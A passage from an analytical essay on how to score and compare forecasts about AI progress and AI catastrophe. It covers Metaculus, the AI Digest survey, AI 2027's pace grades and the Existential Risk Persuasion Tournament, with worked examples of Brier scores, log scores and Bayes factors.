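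Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so his Brier score is 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. Christiano's was worse still, at 0.85. The Ledger's success rate doesn't include either score, because it records whether the event happened, not how likely the forecaster thought it was.

Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in 2025 all the models failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. If a ledger had listed that forecast instead, the same contest would have counted as a success for Christiano.

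### A survey of 421 forecasters

Graders can avoid picking only famous forecasts by asking many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, did this for 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, helped review the results. Half of the 421 participants expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

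Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
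| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on everything else. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, a new OpenAI model, o3, raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before that news and about 10% too high afterwards, but combining the two groups gave an almost perfect forecast.

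The survey's revenue question used an outdated baseline. It listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but the figure for OpenAI was several months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants multiplied the listed number by two or three. Tripling the correct number would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low, so the old figure explains only part of the error.

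The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It abolished the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast. Epoch AI credits the forecasters with getting two of the three right, because they gave those two more than 50%. But the average Brier score of the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

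Cotra, who came third in this survey, found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Todd found that his were far too low on benchmarks and possibly too high on revenue. Both were careful and expected rapid progress, but Cotra made her forecasts in December 2024 for the end of 2025, whereas Todd made most of his in August 2025 for the end of 2026. A lesson such as "forecasters underestimate benchmarks" may therefore not hold from one year to the next.

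The survey also didn't show whose view of the long run was better. Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them by then, but the difference could easily be chance. This makes sense if people who disagree about 2030 often agree about next year's benchmark scores. Some people who expect a long wait think scores will rise quickly but that high scores don't mean much.

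### Why many questions can count as few

More than 100 people gave a range for revenue, but they were all answering one question, so the 58% in the table is one observation about a crowd. If the companies had earned $18 billion, most of the ranges would probably have contained the answer, and the participants would have looked cautious instead of overconfident.

Separate questions can have a similar problem. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, probably because a model that is better at reasoning is better at all of them. Suppose AI passes a given threshold on all five benchmarks in a fast year and on none in a slow year. H thinks there is a 60% chance of a fast year, and J thinks there is a 30% chance. If AI passes all five, someone who treats the results as independent will multiply five Bayes factors of 2 and get 32 in H's favour. The correct Bayes factor is 0.6/0.3, or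 2, because after the first result the other four were certain.

Most cases are less extreme. If the errors on n questions are equally large and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average error is only as informative as it would be from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.7. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

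In Todd's table, the results for FrontierMath, the open mathematics problem and perhaps the programming test all reflect an unexpected improvement in one kind of reasoning. They are good evidence that people underestimated this improvement, but weak evidence that the same people will underestimate AI's effect on jobs. A better test would include questions whose answers depend on different things, such as laws, energy supplies and the habits of employers, but many people would then say that the questions no longer measured progress in AI.

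### Was Metaculus close to chance?

Metaculus has a longer record on AI than any single survey, and people have disagreed about how to read it. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, reported that the site's median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 across all topics. He called the AI score close to random, since answering 50% to every question gets 0.25.

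Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Across all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the score was 0.207. The site's other forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

Whether 0.207 is good depends on the baseline. Metaculus used two baselines, answering 50% every time and choosing probabilities at random. Grilo suggested a third, forecasting the overall frequency of Yes answers for every question. That frequency was 36.5% in his sample of AI questions, and the table assumes the same rate for the 64 questions. The skill score is the fraction by which the forecasts reduced the baseline's penalty.

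| Baseline | Brier score | Skill score of the Metaculus median |
|---|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Always 36.5% | 0.232 | 0.11 |

Random probabilities are a poor baseline, because someone who knows nothing can do better by answering 50%. The third baseline is the hardest to beat, but nobody knew its 36.5% figure in advance.

Metaculus pointed out that some questions are harder than others. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). That score is about 0.207 when p is 29% or 71%, and higher (worse) for anything in between. If the probabilities of events in AI questions are closer to 50% than most, even excellent forecasts will score badly on them. In a simulation, Metaculus found that perfectly calibrated forecasts with the site's average probabilities would have scored worse than 0.207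 nearly a quarter of the time.

This shows that the score is compatible with perfect calibration, but not that the forecasts were very informative. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, also by Grilo, gives a more intuitive comparison. Someone would get a very similar score, 0.210, by assigning 54.2% to every event that happened and 45.8% to every event that didn't. The simulation also treated the 64 questions as independent. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about nine independent questions, and neither side could be confident about the result.

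Metaculus did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. Its median forecasts had an average CRPS of 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over each question's permitted range. The even spread is a weak baseline, though. If a question allows dates up to 2200 when everybody expects an answer by 2040, any sensible forecast will beat it easily.

The timing of the forecasts also matters. One commenter on Grilo's analysis looked up Metaculus's score for all topics and found 0.092 rather than Grilo's 0.126. By default, the site scored forecasts as they stood just before each question resolved, when the answer is often obvious. Grilo had averaged over the whole time each question was open, which is a better way to judge whether Metaculus can give early warning.

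"Near chance" was too harsh, because the site beat every sensible baseline on both kinds of question. But its record on yes-or-no questions about AI was much worse than its general record, so the general record is the wrong number to cite as a reason to trust its AI forecasts.

### How fast is the world moving relative to *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* was graded by its own authors on how fast events were following the scenario. They gave each numerical prediction a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. For example, they had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. If progress in the scenario was steady, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13 is a pace of about 0.2.

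Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace in 2025 at 58% to 66%, which they rounded to 65%. They combined the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combined the categories. When they instead weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The difference arises largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule. If those seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight averaged 53%, the mean of all 15 would be 75%. Giving computing power a fifth of the total weight would lower that to 62%.

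Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to give computing power less weight because they were mostly uncertain about what AI would be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and the lower weight gave them the less flattering number. Another grader could reasonably object that computing power is easy to measure and that some of the other figures are guesses.

#### Two answers for one prediction

One of the most important predictions, about AI's *time horizon* on coding tasks, poses a difficulty beyond weights. METR gives AI systems many software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person who is new to the project. It then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the end of 2025, this was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The 80% time horizon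 is shorter, because an AI is more reliable on shorter tasks. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works.

The 80% time horizon grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which version of the prediction is used. The first figure is based on a typical path from the model behind *AI 2027*, chosen from those that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. The second is based on the path in the published graph, which contained an error. Someone judging the model should use 1.04. But a forecaster's public record should consist of what the public was told, and readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so the record should list 0.66 and note the error.

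#### The 17% dispute

*Uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up research and development on AI software, received the lowest grade. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, argued that uplift was the most important part of the scenario and had reached only 17% of the predicted amount. If so, the headline figure of 65% hid the failure of the main forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% referred to the pace, not the level, and that it was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. After they published the scenario, METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The authors then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025.

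An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Suppose the authors originally thought that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected it to reach 1.6 times by early 2026. They later decide that the true figures were 1.1 in April 2025 and 1.35 in early 2026. Measured from the original starting point, the speedup rose by 0.05 instead of the expected 0.3, which is 17% of the predicted pace. It rose by 0.25, or 83% of the predicted pace, if measured from the corrected starting point.

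The AI Futures Project has said that the grade was arguably too harsh for this reason. It is harsh as a measure of how fast AI was improving, but the authors had also been wrong about how useful AI already was, and a grade that started from the corrected figure would hide that mistake. Second Thoughts corrected its article, but its criticism was still partly valid because the 65% depends on how much weight uplift is given.

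#### Later grades

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the change came from the choice of predictions. The group removed the old benchmark predictions from mid-2025, including the disappointing one about SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power from late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company because it had too little data. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the 65% and the 75% are not directly comparable because they are based on different sets of predictions.

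The choice affects the group's forecasts. The group calculates that a pace of 75% implies an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implies early 2028.

A multiplier cannot include yes-or-no events, such as the merger of China's main AI projects that the scenario places in mid-2026. The group admits that this merger does not seem to have happened. Some of the successful predictions were also too easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that one passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it.

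An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had sounded much more favourable. It found that essentially all the events predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described the world as only about a month behind. But the scenario came out in April, so the world had taken six months to cover five months of it, a pace of 83%. At a pace of 65%, the world would have been about two months behind after the same six months, which also sounds like a small delay.

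It is also unclear whom a slow pace should count against. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031 when they published it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. That is later than Kokotajlo once expected and earlier than Lifland did, though both helped write the scenario.

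By November, the part of the scenario with the worst grade seemed to have become one of the best. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report came five months earlier than in the scenario. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that extra computing power for experiments probably explained some of the acceleration. He added that faster AI research wouldn't show that the resulting systems could outdo experts in every other field. His second point applies to all the grades, because the most important predictions in *AI 2027* are about later events, which nobody has been able to check yet.

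### The records of people who warn of catastrophe

Critics have also judged the track records of people who forecast catastrophe. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, critiqued Yudkowsky's record. He thought many readers were giving Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk more weight than his past forecasts justified.

Garfinkel's two clearest examples were old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cited the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky was confident that a small project could overtake the world without much computing power. Since then, progress has mostly come from large companies spending heavily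 on computers.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that these examples were selective. He had disowned his earliest writing years before, and a full record would include his successes, such as taking advanced AI seriously when few others did. They were right that a list of failures can't show how often someone fails. One could compile a similar list for people who dismiss the danger, including Yann LeCun's claim about what "GPT-5000" would never learn.

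The old forecasts should still count for something. They were confident claims about a new technology causing extinction, which makes them more relevant to Yudkowsky's current views than a forecast about a mathematics contest. We can reasonably give less weight to something a person wrote at 20, but if we leave out everything from before 2008, hardly any of his forecasts of catastrophe have had time to fail.

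The Olympiad result can't cancel these misses either. It favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of 2, while the nanotechnology forecast counts against Yudkowsky relative to people who expected nothing of the kind by 2010. Christiano took no part in that disagreement. To compare the two men properly, we would need many questions that both had answered with probabilities, and they had trouble agreeing on even one such question.

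## Long horizons and rare catastrophes: why waiting settles little

Hardly any forecasts of an AI catastrophe have had time to succeed or fail. One remedy is to ask many people the same questions, record their probabilities and wait. The Forecasting Research Institute started doing this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom were among the tournament's organisers, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

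### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The institute and Rose Hadshar report 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in one post, but the institute and Bridget Williams report 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in another. Williams's figures must be right, because Hadshar's table of answers about AI includes 88 superforecasters.

The superforecasters had earned the title by accurately forecasting events up to a year or two ahead. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that study such risks, so the experts in the study may have been more worried than others in their fields.

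Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed and revised them in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart. In the third stage, the institute combined the teams so that superforecasters and experts could try to persuade each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons over the four stages.

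The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasons and for accurate short-range forecasts. On questions about dates after 2030, it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, because it couldn't wait for the outcomes.

"Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

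| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so their median could easily have been different with another group.

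Despite their other disagreements, the experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger took this as a sign that the experts weren't simply bad with small numbers, since they agreed with the superforecasters where there was historical data to start from.

Four months of argument barely changed anyone's mind, and some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they described large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine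 learning.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), found that the participants most concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. This is possible, but the same pattern would appear if these participants sincerely believed that the danger comes only from much more powerful systems.

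It is also unclear how seriously to take the smallest numbers. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. When the institute surveyed the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages made the estimates about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, most of whom already had considered views or were used to working with probabilities, but didn't say by how much.

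### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities each group had given to four results in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
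| Score reached on MMLU (the 57-subject exam) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups forecast too low, and the superforecasters did worse on all four. Multiplying the Bayes factors gives about 65 in the experts' favour, but faster progress in language models probably explains most of the results, so the real factor is likely much closer to 3.

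The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on two other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

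Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

However, individual participants failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods.

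The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on extinction deserved more trust. They found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on any of the long-run risks. The results therefore don't support dismissing either the experts' 3% on the grounds that superforecasters are better forecasters or the superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that they underestimated AI.

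The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the first table because not everyone answered the survey.) Even with AGI assumed, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before. The four AI results have little bearing on that remaining gap.

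There is little other evidence about whether people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the XPT's organisers. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that nobody had been shown to predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy declined toward chance after about five years. In a later study by Tetlock and others, experts forecasting slow-moving political changes up to 25 years ahead got a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. That score alone doesn't show skill, because if 7.6% of the events happened, giving every event a 7.6% chance would have earned the same score.

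### What resolves in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. They cover US spending on computing research, the share of software in the US economy, labour force participation in rich countries, the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, and several measures of climate and health.

The AI question that most clearly separates the groups is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor is 9 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it is only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour, because the experts also thought a No was very likely.

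On many of the other short-range questions, people who disagreed strongly about extinction gave similar answers. Morris concludes that if worried and unworried people make similar predictions for 2030, the results won't show who is right about 2100. A 2024 project that searched specifically for better questions had little more success.

The institute also plans to use the 2030 answers, and others due in 2050, to measure whether people who are accurate over two years are still accurate over eight or 28 years. This would at least show how well short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy, though not for catastrophes that leave no one able to check the forecasts.

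### Scoring a date before it arrives

Forecasts of a date don't have to wait for the event to get a score. While it has not happened, the penalty so far is

−ln(the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet")

Suppose K and L forecast when AI will pass some milestone. K's median is five years away and L's is 20, and each thinks the chance stays the same from year to year.

| Years without the event | K's probability of "not yet" | K's penalty | L's probability of "not yet" | L's penalty | Bayes factor for L |
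|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.69 | 84% | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.39 | 71% | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 6% | 2.77 | 50% | 0.69 | 8 |

K's forecast can still be reasonable after five uneventful years, even though the median date has passed. After 20 uneventful years, K has to explain an outcome that the forecast gave a one in 16 chance.

The provisional penalty becomes part of the final one. The probability that an event happens in year 8 is the probability that it doesn't happen in the first seven years, multiplied by the probability that it then happens in the eighth. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so

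final penalty = penalty for seven years of "not yet" + penalty for the eighth year

After seven years, K's penalty is 0.97 and L's is 0.24. If the milestone arrives in year 8, K adds 2.04 and L adds 3.38, because K gave that year a 13% chance and L gave it 3.4% (given that the milestone hadn't already happened). K then finishes with the lower penalty, 3.0 to L's 3.6, even though L was ahead for the first seven years. On these numbers, K wins if the milestone arrives within about 13 years, and L wins otherwise.

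Until the event happens, this score always favours whoever gave it a lower chance of having happened by then. Someone who says AI will never pass the milestone gets a perfect score every year until it does, and then an infinite penalty. A table of provisional scores should therefore mark the event as pending and show what each forecaster would score if it happened tomorrow.

Scores also depend on when a forecast was made. Someone who made a forecast in 2020 has had five more years to accumulate penalties than someone who made the same forecast in 2025. For a fair comparison, the scorer can start both in 2025 and use the probabilities that the earlier forecast gives for each later date, given that the event had not happened by 2025.

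Each published revision also needs its own score. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's 50% forecast from January 2025 gets a penalty of 0.69 and his 20% forecast from early 2026 gets 0.22. If we scored only the latest forecast, forecasters could avoid most of the penalty by pushing back their predicted dates shortly before those dates passed.

### What survival to 2100 would show

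The same method applies to extinction, if we treat each group's XPT median as the forecast of one person.

| Year | Superforecasters' penalty if humanity survives | AI experts' penalty if humanity survives | Bayes factor for superforecasters if humanity survives | Bayes factor for experts if AI has caused extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 1.0002 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.0003 | 0.011 | 1.01 | 37 |
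| 2100 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 1.03 | 7.9 |

The ratios in the last row are 99.62% divided by 97% and 3% divided by 0.38%. An observer who thinks the two groups equally credible today should favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to 1 if humanity survives the 78 years. For those odds to reach 10 to 1, humanity would have to survive about 86 such periods at the same level of risk, or roughly 6,700 years.

Extinction would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to record it. Any comparison in 2100 will therefore put the superforecasters slightly ahead, even if the experts are exactly right, because a 3% risk still leaves a 97% chance of survival.

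Survival to 2100 would be stronger evidence against people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 95% chance gives survival only 5%, while the superforecasters give it 99.62%, so if humanity survives, the Bayes factor is 0.9962/0.05, or about 20 in the superforecasters' favour. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance at 33% before the tournament and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the results. Even against his original 33%, survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.5 to 1.

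The catastrophe question is a little better, because up to 90% of humanity could survive to score the forecasts. If AI kills more than a tenth of the population within a five-year period by 2100, the Bayes factor is 12/2.13, or 5.6, in the experts' favour. If it doesn't, the factor is 1.11 in the superforecasters' favour. But we don't want to learn from such a catastrophe, and 2100 is too late for most decisions about AI.

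### Why ignoring a risk looks like skill

Sempere describes a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe every year. One forecaster correctly says 2% each year, and another says 0%. The catastrophe takes 50 years to happen on average, and until it happens, the second forecaster has the better record.

The chance of any ten years passing without the catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Anyone who chooses between these two forecasters by their scores over the last decade will therefore probably choose the one who ignored the risk.

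The Brier score hardly corrects this even after the disaster. If the disaster comes in the 50th year, the first forecaster's penalties add up to 0.98 (49 of 0.0004 and one of 0.96), and the second forecaster's add up to 1. The log score separates them much better, giving the first forecaster a total of 4.9 and the second an infinite penalty. A more careful optimist who said 0.1% every year would have a total of 7.0.

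This makes the success of the no-change method in the XPT less reassuring. A method that assumes nothing unusual will happen should do well on most sets of short-range questions, including those that precede a disaster. Sempere suspects that forecasters who practise on such questions pick up this assumption without knowing where it came from. Forecasters who follow the advice "Things will change more slowly than you think" may do well on questions about next year but badly on questions about the next 30 years.

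Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, observe that the public often examines forecasts only after a disaster. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became famous, but few people asked how many other crises they had predicted. In Italy, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn people before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309, though the scientists were later acquitted.

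Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show how misleading it can be to judge forecasters only on extreme outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about a series of random quantities, and another, the alarmist, deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the alarmist's was 2.51. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the alarmist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

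Anyone comparing forecasters of catastrophe should therefore decide in advance which forecasts to count, and include the years when nothing happened as well as the year of the catastrophe. This removes the advantage of forecasters who always warn of catastrophe, but those who say 0% still have an advantage until one happens.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of disaster may also lead people to prevent it. If a government imposes strict controls after reading that an AI disaster is likely, and no disaster follows, critics can say the forecaster exaggerated and the forecaster can say the controls worked. That outcome is compatible with both claims.

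Suppose M thinks the chance of a disaster is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they impose strict controls, and thinks there is a 75% chance that they will. M's overall probability is

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%

N, who thinks the risk is 6.5% whatever governments do, will publish the same number. The published forecasts don't show that they disagree about whether controls are worth having.

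If M publishes all three probabilities, readers can see the difference, but they still can't score all three. Once governments impose the controls, nobody can test the 20%, because it assumed there would be no controls. Sempere makes this point about forecasts that assume no preventive measures. The problem especially affects warnings, because people act on the most successful ones.

Publishing a forecast can even make it wrong. Suppose governments are certain to impose controls if M announces a risk of 10% or more, and certain to do nothing otherwise. The true risk is then 2% if M announces 10% or more and 20% if M announces less, so no number M can publish will be correct. If governments respond more gradually, M may be able to publish a correct forecast. For example, if the chance of controls is 5% for every percentage point of announced risk, M should announce about 10.5%, which makes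 controls about 53% likely and produces a risk of about 10.5%.

XPT participants had to give "all-things-considered" probabilities, which meant guessing what governments and companies would do. Williams calls this a limitation, and Morris proposes asking instead how likely a disaster is under particular policies. The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction with its latest forecasts, which assume no deliberate slowdown.

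Forecasters who follow this advice have to say exactly what response they are assuming. "No safety measures" is too vague for AI. A commenter on an essay about extinction probabilities compared AI risk with the risk from asteroids, which we can calculate as if nobody would try to divert one. Climate researchers can likewise describe a future in which nobody makes a special effort to cut emissions. But an AI company works on making its systems reliable and controllable because customers want that, so there is no obvious line between ordinary product development and preventing a catastrophe. A forecaster could assume something more specific, such as that no country passes AI laws stricter than those already in force.

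Forecasts of disaster under different policies don't necessarily show what the policies achieve. Governments may be more likely to impose controls after a series of frightening accidents. A forecaster could then reasonably give a higher probability of disaster with controls than without them, even if the controls reduce the risk. To find out whether controls help, we would need to ask forecasters about two worlds that are alike until the government decides whether to impose them.

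### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

If neither waiting nor short-range records can tell us much about forecasts of extinction, governments might do better to ignore them, as two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the release of open AI models, owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained number isn't such a reason. They don't object to these forecasts as an academic exercise, or deny that a unique event can in principle have a probability.

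They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The usual one is to count past cases. Car insurers can do this because they have records of similar drivers, and an estimate is still useful even if their choice of records changes it by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. We can't learn from any of these how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

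Another way is to reason from a reliable theory. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can use physics to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters agreed about natural risks such as asteroids but differed eightfold about AI, which gives this contrast some support.

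That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below about 0.12%. The forecasters' written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation about what an AI might do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone's success at predicting elections is no reason to trust their forecast of an alien landing, and that ordinary track records can't be used to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be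 95% sure that the first had the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a related result for forecasts of quantities, such as rainfall or financial losses. No proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish a forecast that gives extreme values the right probabilities from one that gives them the wrong probabilities.

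However, the figures of a hundred million and a trillion depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. Roughly 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of these need to concern events with a chance below 1%. A crude exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated risks and none happens, their own forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that.

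So we could test whether a person generally exaggerates rare risks, but there aren't 300 risks that resemble extinction by AI. The lack of past cases therefore remains the hardest part of the argument to answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the published numbers to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the log score penalizes a forecast of 0% so heavily that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. They set aside possible biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

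The point about the log score is weaker than the others. Suppose somebody thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Their best forecast under a proper scoring rule is the average, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower. But if their beliefs are right, the disaster will happen in 0.505% of such cases, so the scoring rule has not inflated the forecast.

Finally, they worry about how governments would use the numbers. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify almost any measure, including stopping AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They also think forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects can be useful, because people can build a track record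 on those.

#### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

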